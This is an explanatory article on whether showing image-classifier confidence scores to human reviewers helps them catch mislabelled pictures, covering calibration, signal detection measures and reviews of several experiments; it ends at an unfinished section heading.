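# Does showing model confidence to human reviewers change how well they find misclassified images?

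## What does a reviewer do, and how is accuracy at finding errors measured?

An image classifier is a computer program that gives each picture a label from a fixed list, such as "fox", "bicycle" or "benign mole". Even a good classifier gets some labels wrong, so where mistakes matter, a person often checks its work. This reviewer looks at each picture with its label, keeps the correct labels and fixes the rest. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) mentions training autonomous vehicles and detecting misinformation among the uses of this arrangement. Police work is another use. London's Metropolitan Police took an interest in classifiers that could help process digital evidence and spare officers some of the graphic material, according to *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (Ingram, Moreton and colleagues, 2021).

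Most classifiers also give each label a confidence score from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%), which software can show beside the label or leave out. Testing whether the score helps reviewers find more of the wrong labels is difficult because experiments give reviewers quite different tasks, and "better at finding errors" can refer to several measures that do not always improve together.

### Where the score comes from

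The last layer of a neural network produces one raw number for each possible label. A function called softmax turns these raw numbers into positive values that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw number for label $k$, and $K$ is the number of labels. The classifier outputs the label with the largest $p_k$, and that largest value is usually the confidence score. Suppose a network with three labels produces 2.0 for "fox", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.1 for "wolf". Softmax gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the classifier labels the picture "fox" with a confidence score of 66%.

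This arithmetic does not guarantee that labels with a score of 66% are right 66% of the time. Calibration is the match between scores and actual accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a score of 0.8, of which about 80 should be right if the classifier is calibrated. To check a classifier, an analyst sorts its labels into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of labels in that bin that are right. In this invented case, the classifier has labelled 1,000 pictures, and 100 of the labels are wrong.

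| Score range | Pictures | Average score | Right labels | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.98 | 665 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.87 | 170 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 50 | 0.75 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 50 | 0.65 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of pictures in each bin:

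$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of pictures in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of pictures, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average score. For the table above, this comes to 0.7 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.03.

That is a small calibration error, but 35 of the 100 wrong labels are in the top row. Even perfect calibration would not eliminate these high-confidence errors. If the 700 labels in that row, with an average score of 0.98, were right exactly 98% of the time, 14 would still be wrong. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) describes a search for such errors in classifiers that had first been recalibrated, so that the errors found would not simply be the result of bad scores.

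Guo and colleagues studied how well calibrated image classifiers are by comparing a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one on the same images. The older network's average score closely matched its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average score was well above its accuracy. They linked this overconfidence to larger models and weaker regularisation (the techniques that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely), but did not claim to have proved the cause. They also found that temperature scaling, a correction that takes little computation, worked well on most datasets. It divides all the network's raw outputs by one constant, which changes the scores but not the labels.

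Later work qualifies the 2017 result. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families of image models are both highly accurate and well calibrated. But Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, still describe modern networks as poorly calibrated and overconfident even when wrong. A classifier's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, so someone has to check its calibration.

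### Three versions of the job

In the most direct form of label checking, a reviewer sees one image at a time with the classifier's label, accepts or rejects the label, and may have to supply a replacement. Ingram and colleagues used this format, letting participants keep the label under the image, overwrite it, or write "No" if they thought it was wrong but had no better label. Beck and colleagues also used it, but with numbers that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables instead of images.

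The experiment by Ingram and colleagues only partly resembles real work, though. Exactly half of the labels were wrong, and few people would deploy a classifier with that error rate. Participants also had to set three rating sliders for every picture, one of them before the label appeared, and they took an average of 17 seconds per picture.

In other experiments, the reviewer scans a page of labelled pictures and changes only the labels that look wrong. This is probably closer to bulk checking, where most pictures get a glance and a few need a correction. But it makes accuracy harder to measure, because a reviewer who leaves a label unchanged may have judged it right or may never have looked at it. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and their collaborators have run related monitoring tasks, including Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of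 Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, and Jessup, Alarcon and Harris, whose 130 participants monitored a model that sorted images into bins.

In answer-first experiments, the reviewer labels the picture alone, sees the classifier's answer, and then makes a final decision. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) used this sequence with photographs of cities, and *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) used it with predictions of people's income. This design records what each reviewer would have said without help, but it is the design least like label checking. Someone who has labelled every picture from scratch has already done most of the work that the classifier was supposed to save, and may also be reluctant to give up a first answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets and estimated that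 people who disagreed with correct AI advice switched to it only 34% of the time.

### What to count

A reviewer's decision about a label can end in one of four ways.

| | The label is wrong | The label is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects it | Caught error | False rejection |
| Reviewer accepts it | Missed error | Correct label kept |

Error recall is the share of wrong labels that the reviewer rejects. The false rejection rate is the share of correct labels that the reviewer rejects. Beck and colleagues call the false rejection rate "overcorrection". Their "undercorrection" is the share of wrong labels that the reviewer misses, or one minus error recall.

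Final label accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct after the review. It depends on the replacement labels as well as on finding errors. For example, a reviewer who changes a jackal's label from "fox" to "wolf" has caught an error but left final label accuracy unchanged.

Review time, usually measured in seconds per picture, also matters because a display that helps a little but doubles the time may not be worthwhile. Longer reviews are not reliably better. In Beck and colleagues' regressions, participants who spent longer were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct values, and the raw correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero.

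Over-reliance means accepting a wrong label that the reviewer would have rejected without the model's output. Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, describe it as blindly following the system instead of using one's own judgement. Many researchers use the word for any acceptance of a wrong answer, but that includes errors the reviewer would have missed anyway, for example because they cannot tell a jackal from a fox. To measure over-reliance in the strict sense, an experimenter needs to know how reviewers label the images without the model, either by asking the same reviewers beforehand or by using a comparison group who never see the model's labels.

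Final label accuracy, the figure most people would ask for first, can hide a lot about how reviewers performed. The classifier in the calibration table labeled 1,000 pictures and got 100 wrong, so without any review, 900 labels are right. For simplicity, we assume that reviewers who reject a wrong label always replace it with the right one, and that every false rejection turns a correct label into a wrong one.

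Suppose two reviewers each check the same 1,000 labels, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewer A catches 60 of the wrong labels and rejects 10 correct ones, leaving 900 + 60 − 10 = 950 right labels. Reviewer B catches 90 and rejects 40 correct ones, leaving 900 + 90 − 40 = 950. Both finish at 95% accuracy, but A missed 40 of the classifier's errors and introduced 10 new ones, while B missed 10 and introduced 40. A hospital that wanted to find every malignant tumour mislabelled "benign" would much prefer B.

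### Sensitivity and readiness to reject

Error recall is a flawed measure of skill because a reviewer who rejects everything scores 100%. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, addresses this by separating how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the two answers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue for applying it to people who look for errors in AI output, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) takes the same approach to monitoring AI systems.

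The idea is that each label gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong labels give more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, so some correct labels look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer rejects whatever passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations, on the assumption that both follow bell curves of equal width:

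$$d' = z(\text{error recall}) - z(\text{false rejection rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $z(0.1)$ is about −1.28. A reviewer who rejects wrong and correct labels at the same rate has a d′ of 0, however high that rate is. The criterion, $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}[z(\text{error recall}) + z(\text{false rejection rate})]$, measures the reviewer's threshold, and a reviewer with a lower $c$ rejects labels more readily.

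Now suppose A's software starts showing confidence scores. A becomes more cautious and rejects 80 of the 100 wrong labels and 40 of the 900 correct ones.

| | Error recall | False rejection rate | Final label accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A, no scores | 60% | 1.1% | 95% | 2.54 | 1.02 |
| Reviewer A, with scores | 80% | 4.4% | 94% | 2.54 | 0.43 |
| Reviewer B | 90% | 4.4% | 95% | 2.98 | 0.21 |

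With the display, reviewer A finds a third more errors, but A's d′ is unchanged because A rejects more correct and incorrect labels alike and is no better at telling them apart. Since correct labels far outnumber incorrect ones, final label accuracy drops by one percentage point. Reviewer B makes as many false rejections as A but catches ten more errors, because B's sensitivity is higher.

Rejecting labels more readily raises final label accuracy when errors are common but lowers it when they are rare. If half of the 1,000 labels were wrong, as in the design of Ingram and colleagues, and A's two rates stayed the same, the shift that lowered A's final label accuracy by a point would instead raise it from about 79% to about 88%. So a gain in final accuracy in an experiment with many errors may not carry over to ordinary checking. Error recall and the false rejection rate should transfer somewhat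 better, although reviewers who seldom see an error may well change their thresholds too.

In real experiments, thresholds can shift without a significant change in sensitivity. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, working either alone or with one of four kinds of AI support. The three kinds that included a recommendation lowered the threshold for reporting a theme by 0.19 to 0.34 on $c$, but neither sensitivity (d′) nor accuracy differed significantly between conditions. The largest shift came with a recommendation plus explanations and uncertainty cues, but because these were combined, it is unclear which was responsible. The comparison with label checking is loose because the threshold was for reporting a theme, not for rejecting the AI's answer.

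Beck and colleagues found that participants flagged fewer values when they also had to type the right value for each one they flagged as wrong. In the regressions, their false rejections fell and their accuracy did not change, which looks more like a higher threshold for flagging than a change in skill. By contrast, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that training raised analysts' d′ for telling AI-generated images from real ones by 0.36, with no significant shift in criterion. A confidence display that made reviewers better at finding errors would similarly raise their d′.

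Two technical points affect how to read published values of d′. The formula gives no finite value when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, which happens easily when each reviewer sees only a few wrong labels. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), this lowered d′ from 5.50 to 3.41 for one AI model with a perfect hit rate. Researchers also differ in what they treat as the signal. Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. Swapping the roles of correct and wrong advice leaves d′ unchanged and flips the sign of $c$. But they also calculate d′ only over cases where the person and the AI disagree, so their values are not interchangeable with those from a plain accept-or-reject task.

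### The comparison that the question needs

To measure the effect of confidence scores, an experimenter has to compare review with and without them while keeping everything else the same, including the images and the classifier's labels. The experimenter can randomly assign reviewers to see the scores or not, or have each reviewer work under both conditions on different images and vary which images appear with scores. Ingram and colleagues took the second approach, randomly matching sets of images to four interfaces, one of which showed no scores. *Are You Really Sure?* also compares conditions with and without the AI's confidence, but its participants judged income profiles.

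Much of the research that involves confidence scores doesn't isolate the effect of showing them. Desmond and colleagues had 54 people sort customers' messages into 21 categories, and those with AI assistance were 6% more accurate than those without. The assistance combined suggested labels, a list cut down to the five most probable labels, and bars showing their probabilities, so the bars may have contributed nothing. Comparing reviewers' results on high-score and low-score labels within one display doesn't isolate the effect either, because images that are hard for the classifier to label may also be hard for people. An experiment that shows everyone a score, accurate for some and misleading for others, can establish that misleading scores do more harm than accurate ones, but not whether reviewers would have done better with no score.

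## Why might a confidence score help a reviewer, and why might it mislead?

A confidence score gives the reviewer evidence about whether a label is right, which they can combine with what they see in the image. A reviewer with many labels to check will also probably look hardest at the ones with low scores. Either effect could help the reviewer find more errors overall, but both make high-confidence errors easier to miss.

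### The score as evidence

Suppose a classifier labels a picture "fox", and the reviewer thinks the ears look wrong for a fox. How much this should count depends on how often pictures look this wrong when the label is wrong, compared with when it is right. If it happens five times as often with wrong labels, the visual evidence is 5 to 1 against the label. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, combines this evidence with the score:

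$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid s,v)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid s,v)} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{P(v\mid\text{right})}{P(v\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Here $s$ is the score, $v$ is what the reviewer sees, and the last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is 1/5 in this case. A score of 95% implies odds of 19 to 1 that the label is right. Multiplying by 1/5 gives 3.8 to 1, or about 79%, so the reviewer should keep the label. A score of 60% implies odds of 1.5 to 1, which fall to 0.3 to 1, or about 23%, so the reviewer should reject the label.

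A reviewer without scores who knows only that 90% of the labels are right starts with odds of 9 to 1 that each label is right. The same visual evidence lowers the odds to 1.8 to 1, or a 64% chance that the label is right, so the reviewer keeps both labels. In this example, the score helps by changing the decision about the second label.

A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should reject a label only if the evidence against it is stronger than the odds implied by the score, which are 1.5 to 1 at 60%, 19 to 1 at 95% and 99 to 1 at 99%. In signal detection terms, the threshold for rejection rises with the score. If the scores are well calibrated, this should raise d′ over a whole batch, because more of the rejections fall on wrong labels.

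But scores make some errors harder to catch. If a wrong label has a score of 95% and the visual evidence is 12 to 1 against it, a reviewer without scores would reject it and a reviewer with scores would keep it. The second reviewer's reasoning is sound, since about 61% of such labels are right. Reviewers should set a stricter standard where missed errors are very harmful. A hospital that considered a missed error four times as bad as a false rejection should reject even a label with a 79% chance of being right.

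Poor calibration is more damaging. If labels scored 95% are right only 70% of the time, the odds that such a label is right start at 2.3 to 1, and visual evidence of 5 to 1 against the label lowers its chance of being right to about 32%. A reviewer who takes the score at face value calculates 79%, and so keeps a label that is probably wrong. A reviewer who knew the classifier's record could correct for this, but the score doesn't include that record.

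### When the same pictures are hard for both

Multiplying the odds this way assumes that the score and the visual evidence are independent, given whether the label is right. Among wrongly labeled images, a suspicious appearance must be equally common at low and high scores, and the same must hold among correctly labeled ones.

Blurred photographs could easily break this assumption. Blur may lower a classifier's score even when its label is right, and may also make that correct label look doubtful to a person. Among labels scored 60%, a suspicious look might then be only 1.25 times as common with wrong labels as with correct ones, instead of five times. The odds that a suspicious-looking label is correct would be 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2 to 1, or about 55%, so the reviewer should keep it. Someone who used the original ratio of 5 to 1 would reject it, in effect counting the blur twice.

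A confidence score gives a reviewer more information when the classifier and the reviewer find different pictures hard. If they find exactly the same pictures hard, a low score mostly marks pictures the reviewer can already see are difficult.

### How far human and machine mistakes overlap

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of this overlap called error consistency:

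$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement, $p_{\text{obs}}$, is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. The expected agreement, $p_{\text{exp}}$, is the share their accuracies would give if their errors were independent. A κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they make errors on exactly the same pictures. Suppose a person and a classifier each label 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly. By chance, both would be wrong on about 10 of the same pictures. With a κ of 0.3, that number would be about 37, so a person working alone would mislabel about 37 of the 100 pictures the classifier gets wrong.

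Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen image networks on altered pictures. For line drawings, and for pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, κ between people and networks was close to zero. The networks agreed with one another even more than people agreed with other people.

Newer models make errors that are somewhat more like people's. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, measured a κ of 0.28 between people and a large model trained on images with text. Blurring the pictures before giving them to the model raised it to 0.37. *LAION-C* (2025), a test of models trained on web-scale data, reports κ values between 0.15 and 0.45. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared people and models on pictures that people found similarly difficult, and found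 that people shared more errors with each other than with almost any model. They also found some "false leads", pictures that lead people and models to the same wrong answer. These are especially bad for label checking, because the classifier's wrong label also looks right to the reviewer.

These figures call for caution for several reasons. In the data Wolff and colleagues used, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, while a reviewer can look for as long as the job allows. Klein, Meyen and colleagues explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) that a large difference in accuracy also limits how high κ can go. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low overlap in earlier results to differences in accuracy. Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to earlier results and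 concluded that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that many of the differences between models are too small to trust. Their reanalysis and the studies by Xu and colleagues and by Wolff and colleagues all use the same collection of human answers, so they are not independent confirmations.

Low scores are more useful to a reviewer if people tend to do well on the pictures that get them. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared thirteen classifiers with human labels for 10,000 photographs in ten categories. The classifiers' accuracy rose in step with their confidence (a slope of 1.00), while human accuracy rose much less (a slope of 0.11). On the pictures with low scores, people were more accurate than the classifiers. This suggests that a person can catch many of the errors that get low scores. People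 and classifiers did find some of the same pictures hard, though, because classifiers struggled with pictures that took people a long time or that people disagreed about.

In Liu and colleagues' study, one classifier labelled 85.0% of the pictures correctly and one set of human labels was 81.9% correct, but at least one of the two was right for 95.8%. The human labels were therefore wrong for about 28% of the pictures that the classifier got wrong, compared with 18% of all pictures. A second classifier was wrong on only 10% of all pictures but on about half of the first one's errors. So the human labels were a much better check on the first classifier than the second classifier was, despite being less accurate overall. The remaining 72% is not an estimate of error recall, because these people labelled the pictures from scratch, and someone who sees a plausible wrong label may accept it.

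Whether people and classifiers find the same pictures hard probably depends on why the pictures are hard. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) added different amounts of noise to photographs and asked 132 people to classify them. The classifiers had low accuracy on the pictures that left people unsure. Noise removes information that both people and classifiers need, but a clear photograph may confuse a classifier for reasons that don't affect people. If so, a confidence score should add more to what a reviewer can already see when the photograph is clear than when it is dark or blurred.

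### The score as a guide to attention

The odds calculation treats the visual evidence as fixed, but reviewers can get more evidence from a picture by looking more carefully. Someone checking 1,000 labels, each with a confidence score, may inspect the low-scored ones closely and skim the rest. *Are You Really Sure?*, which reports the experiments on income prediction, mentions an earlier design by Rastogi and colleagues that encouraged something similar. Their design adjusted the time people had for each decision according to the AI's confidence, to promote more analytical thinking when that confidence was low.

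Whether this finds more errors depends on how many of the errors have low scores. In this invented example, a reviewer without scores catches 80% of wrong labels. With scores, the same reviewer catches 95% of the low-scored errors and 60% of the high-scored ones. If $q$ is the share of errors with low scores, then

$$\text{error recall} = 0.95q + 0.60(1-q) = 0.60 + 0.35q$$

Error recall reaches 80% when $q$, the share of errors with low scores, is 0.20 ÷ 0.35, or about 57%. It rises to 84.5% if 70% of the errors have low scores and falls to 74% if only 40% do.

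The break-even point is above one half because the reviewer gains 15 percentage points on low-scored errors and loses 20 on high-scored ones. Suppose a more careful reviewer caught 90% of errors without scores, but had the same two catch rates as the first reviewer with them. This reviewer would gain only 5 points and lose 30, which would raise the break-even point to about 86%. Reviewers who already check everything thoroughly would therefore lose the most by skimming.

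The result also depends on where the reviewer starts to skim. In the calibration table in the first section, 65 of the classifier's 100 errors have scores below 0.9, but only 35 have scores below 0.8. Error recall is about 83% if the reviewer skims everything above 0.9, but about 72% if they skim everything above 0.8, in which case showing the scores does harm. Skimming only above 0.9 leaves 300 labels to inspect closely instead of 100, and a real reviewer might not keep up a 95% catch rate for that long.

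Good calibration does not guarantee that showing scores will help. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 9,500 labels a score of 98% and 500 labels a score of 70%. It makes 190 errors in the first group and 150 in the second, so only 44% of its errors have low scores. At the same catch rates, error recall falls from 80% to about 75%. A low-scored label is far more likely to be wrong, but most errors have high scores because there are so many more high-scored labels.

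Lower recall may still be acceptable if the review becomes much faster. A reviewer who spends 10 seconds on each of 1,000 images takes 10,000 seconds. Spending 20 seconds on 300 of them and 4 seconds on the other 700 takes 8,800 seconds, or 12% less. False rejections may also change, since a closer look can show that a label that seemed wrong is correct.

The effects on evidence and attention both make high-confidence errors harder to catch. The reviewer needs stronger visual evidence to reject a label with a high score, but collects less of it when skimming. The catch rates here are invented, though, and the evidence on whether reviewers' attention really shifts this way is discussed with the studies of display formats.

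### The reviewer's own confidence

Reviewers don't have an exact likelihood ratio to work with. They only feel more or less sure, and that feeling can itself be badly calibrated. Suppose a label has a score of 75%, so the starting odds are 3 to 1 that it is right. If the visual evidence against it is really 2 to 1, the label has a 60% chance of being right and the reviewer should keep it, but an overconfident reviewer who treats the evidence as 5 to 1 will reject it. If the evidence is really 5 to 1, the label has only a 38% chance of being right, but an underconfident reviewer who treats the evidence as 2 to 1 will keep it.

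People seem to weigh their own confidence against the model's. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this with 703 people playing a card game. In each round, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They gave their confidence, saw the AI's confidence that the card was red, and could then change their guess. On average, players were more likely to make red their final guess when either their own confidence in red or the AI's was higher.

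This sounds sensible, but it can fail even with a perfectly calibrated score. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that there are infinitely many situations in which no rule that puts more trust in higher scores can be the best one. The reason is that a score can be right on average without being right at each level of the person's own confidence. Here is an invented case with 100 labels at each of two scores:

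| | Reviewer doubts the label | Reviewer is sure of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 90% | 6 of 16 right (38%) | 84 of 84 right (100%) |
| Score of 70% | 30 of 50 right (60%) | 40 of 50 right (80%) |

Both scores are perfectly calibrated, since 90 of the labels scored 90% and 70 of those scored 70% are right. Yet when the reviewer doubts a label, the best policy is to reject it if it scored 90% and keep it if it scored 70%. This could happen if the classifier's high-confidence errors were obvious to a person, while its low scores went with blurred pictures that made people doubt correct labels too.

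Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the model's confidence "aligned" with the person's when such reversals do not occur. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the scores separately for each level of the person's confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows theoretically that perfect alignment can make the best decision policy quicker to learn.

In the card game, the experimenters varied alignment by changing which cards the players saw, while keeping the AI perfectly calibrated. Players whose first guess was not the best one switched to the best guess more often in the better-aligned groups, by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. Adjusting the AI's scores to fit the players' confidence had a much smaller effect, about 2 points. Every player saw a score, so the game does not show whether seeing a score is better than seeing none. Players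 also had a clear numerical basis for their confidence, which a reviewer looking at a photograph does not have.

The first experiment in *Are You Really Sure?* links poorly calibrated self-confidence to poor use of AI advice. Among its 94 participants, those with worse-calibrated self-confidence made more final errors both when the AI was wrong and when it was right (correlations of 0.34 and 0.40). Part of this link may reflect skill, because people who are bad at a task and don't realise it will score poorly on all of these measures. A later experiment in the paper gives stronger evidence because it compared people who had help calibrating their self-confidence with people who had none. The help improved accuracy and made people less likely to reject correct suggestions, but it did not reduce their acceptance of wrong ones.

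A displayed score can also change how sure people feel. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's confidence. This improved some participants' calibration, but others became more overconfident and therefore adopted fewer of the AI's correct predictions. In the odds calculation, a reviewer whose self-confidence shifts this way also counts the score twice, once as the model's confidence and again as part of their own.

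People can still combine their own judgment with a classifier's well under good conditions. In the noisy-image experiment by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, participants with AI help were nearly as accurate as if they had picked the right answer whenever either they or the classifier had it. Even when they had little confidence in their answers, they did much better than they would have by always following the classifier. The AI help combined labels with shading for confidence, so it is unclear how much the shading contributed. Participants also saw the correct answer after every picture, so they could learn how far to trust the classifier and themselves. Reviewers checking new labels usually don't get that feedback.

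## What happens when reviewers work with and without confidence scores?

The 2022 experiment with noisy photographs left unclear how much the confidence shading had helped people use the classifier's labels. The same team then compared displays with and without the shading in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023). They found that the shading helped people who worked with a good classifier and harmed those who worked with a bad one. Few other experiments have asked people to judge images both with and without a classifier's confidence.

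### Noisy photographs with good and bad classifiers

The 135 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each sorted 192 photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear", "bicycle" and "oven". Most of the photographs had some noise added. Participants first picked a category without advice and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They then saw the classifier's advice and gave a final answer, after which the software showed them the correct category.

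The experimenters made three classifiers by varying the amount of extra training they gave one network, VGG-19. They measured unaided human performance in a pilot study of 145 people. The weakest classifier, which had no extra training, performed well below that level, the middle one came close to it, and the strongest exceeded it. Each participant worked with only one classifier and one display. The display without confidence highlighted only the classifier's top category, always in the same green. The display with confidence shaded all 16 categories from white to dark green according to their probabilities.

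| Classifier | Participants with and without confidence | Odds of a correct final answer when confidence was shown | Odds of changing the first answer when confidence was shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 23 and 24 | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| Middle | 23 and 24 | No significant difference | 41% higher |
| Strongest | 20 and 21 | 14% higher | 30% lower |

Percentage changes in odds look larger than the corresponding changes in accuracy. Suppose participants with the weakest classifier were right 75% of the time without the shading, which is odds of 3 to 1. Odds 23% lower with the shading would mean they were right about 70% of the time. If participants with the strongest classifier were right 80% of the time without the shading, odds 14% higher with it would mean about 82%. These baselines are invented, but Tejeda Lemus and colleagues also describe the effects on accuracy as small.

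The researchers think the gain occurs because people who see the classifier's confidence can ignore its advice when they are sure of their own answer and the classifier is unsure. People who don't see it have to rely on their general impression of the classifier, so they follow a good one too often. The researchers suggest that poor calibration caused the loss. The weakest classifier had the largest calibration error, so its dark green shading may have misled people. But it was also the least accurate of the three, and the researchers acknowledge that their results cannot separate the two causes.

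Chance differences in skill between the groups could also explain much of the pattern. Different people saw the two displays, with only 20 to 24 in each group. Someone who is good at recognising noisy photographs will change fewer first answers and end up with more correct ones. Participants who saw the strongest classifier's confidence did both, compared with those who did not see it. With the weakest classifier, those who saw confidence changed more answers and got fewer right, as a less skilled group would.

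The regressions adjusted for the level of noise, but the paper describes no adjustment for the accuracy of participants' first answers or for other differences between people. The 95% confidence intervals run from 10% to 36% for the loss and from 2% to 28% for the gain. They are about as narrow as they would be if each decision had come from a different person, but 47 people made the roughly 9,000 decisions with the weakest classifier. Decisions by the same person tend to be similar, so these intervals understate the uncertainty.

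The experiment doesn't fully isolate the confidence score either, because the shading also showed the classifier's other candidates. Someone who had answered "dog" might see "bear" in a paler green and switch to it without considering how confident the classifier was. This could explain some of the extra changes with the weakest and middle classifiers.

If the loss with the weakest classifier is real, it occurred even though participants got feedback after each of the 192 photographs and could have learned that the shading was unreliable. Reviewers without feedback might be misled for longer.

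### Checking labels one at a time

The study by Ingram and colleagues was closer to ordinary label checking because participants saw the classifier's label before giving any label of their own. The 74 participants were mostly students at the University of Glasgow, and the labels came from AlexNet, a 2012 image network. Each person checked 40 images with each of four interfaces. One showed no score, one coloured the label red, yellow or green for low, medium or high confidence, one gave the score as a percentage, and one showed a bar chart of the five most probable labels. Each set of 40 had 20 wrong labels, and half of the images were cropped and blurred.

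| | Clear images | Cropped and blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels accepted | 6.6% | 31.3% |
| Correct labels accepted | 86.9% | 60.2% |
| Approximate d′ | 2.6 | 0.75 |

Participants rejected 93.4% of the wrong labels and 13.1% of the correct ones on clear images, compared with 68.7% and 39.8% on blurred images. Blurring made them much worse at telling wrong labels from correct ones, as measured by d′, which fell from $z(0.934) - z(0.131) = 1.50 + 1.12$, or about 2.6, to $z(0.687) - z(0.398) = 0.49 + 0.26 = 0.75$. It hardly changed their overall readiness to reject labels, as measured by the criterion $c$, which was close to zero for both clear (−0.19) and blurred (−0.11) images.

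These values of d′ pool all participants and all four interfaces, so they show how hard the task was but don't measure the effect of the scores. Some of the false rejections may also have been harmless, because participants typed their own replacements and the researchers counted any replacement as a rejection. For example, changing a correct but vague label to a more specific one would count as a false rejection.

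To see whether the scores helped, we have to compare the interfaces:

| Interface | All labels accepted | Seconds per image | Participants who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 46.2% | 16.4 | 7% |
| Coloured label | 45.3% | 17.1 | 17% |
| Percentage | 46.2% | 18.2 | 26% |
| Bar chart | 47.3% | 19.2 | 50% |

The acceptance rates combine correct and wrong labels, so they can't show whether reviewers became more accurate. A reviewer could accept more correct labels and fewer wrong ones and still have the same overall rate. If an interface helped reviewers tell correct labels from wrong ones, it would change the gap between the acceptance rates for the two, which statisticians call an interaction between interface and label correctness. Ingram and colleagues found no such interaction, and the effect of the interface did not depend on whether the image was blurred either. They found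 a small overall effect of interface on acceptance, but no two interfaces differed significantly.

The percentage display is the cleanest test of a confidence score because it added only a number. The bar chart, like the green shading in the experiment by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, also gave reviewers other labels to consider. Participants accepted almost exactly the same share of labels with the percentage as with no score.

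Participants spent 4% longer on each image with the coloured label than with no score, 11% longer with the percentage and 17% longer with the bar chart. The differences were clearest between the bar chart and each of the other interfaces. At these speeds, checking 1,000 images would take about 47 minutes longer with the bar chart than with no score. Participants didn't report a heavier workload, and 93% liked one of the score displays best. People's preferences are therefore a poor guide to whether a display helps them find errors.

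Ingram and colleagues, who mainly studied trust, suggest several reasons why the scores didn't raise participants' trust in the classifier. Participants may have found the displays hard to interpret, or may have had little need for them because they could identify most of the objects themselves. They may also have thought a classifier that was wrong half the time was too unreliable for its confidence to matter. All three reasons could also explain why the scores didn't seem to help participants find errors. Having little need for the scores is a plausible explanation for the clear images, where participants already caught 93% of the wrong labels, but not for the blurred ones, where they missed almost a third and still showed no sign of benefiting.

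Three of the four researchers were affiliated with Qumodo, a London research and development company that supported the work. They declared no known conflicts of interest. A company that builds such tools might hope to find that its displays work, so the affiliation gives little reason to doubt a finding of no benefit.

### A warning that the classifier is unsure

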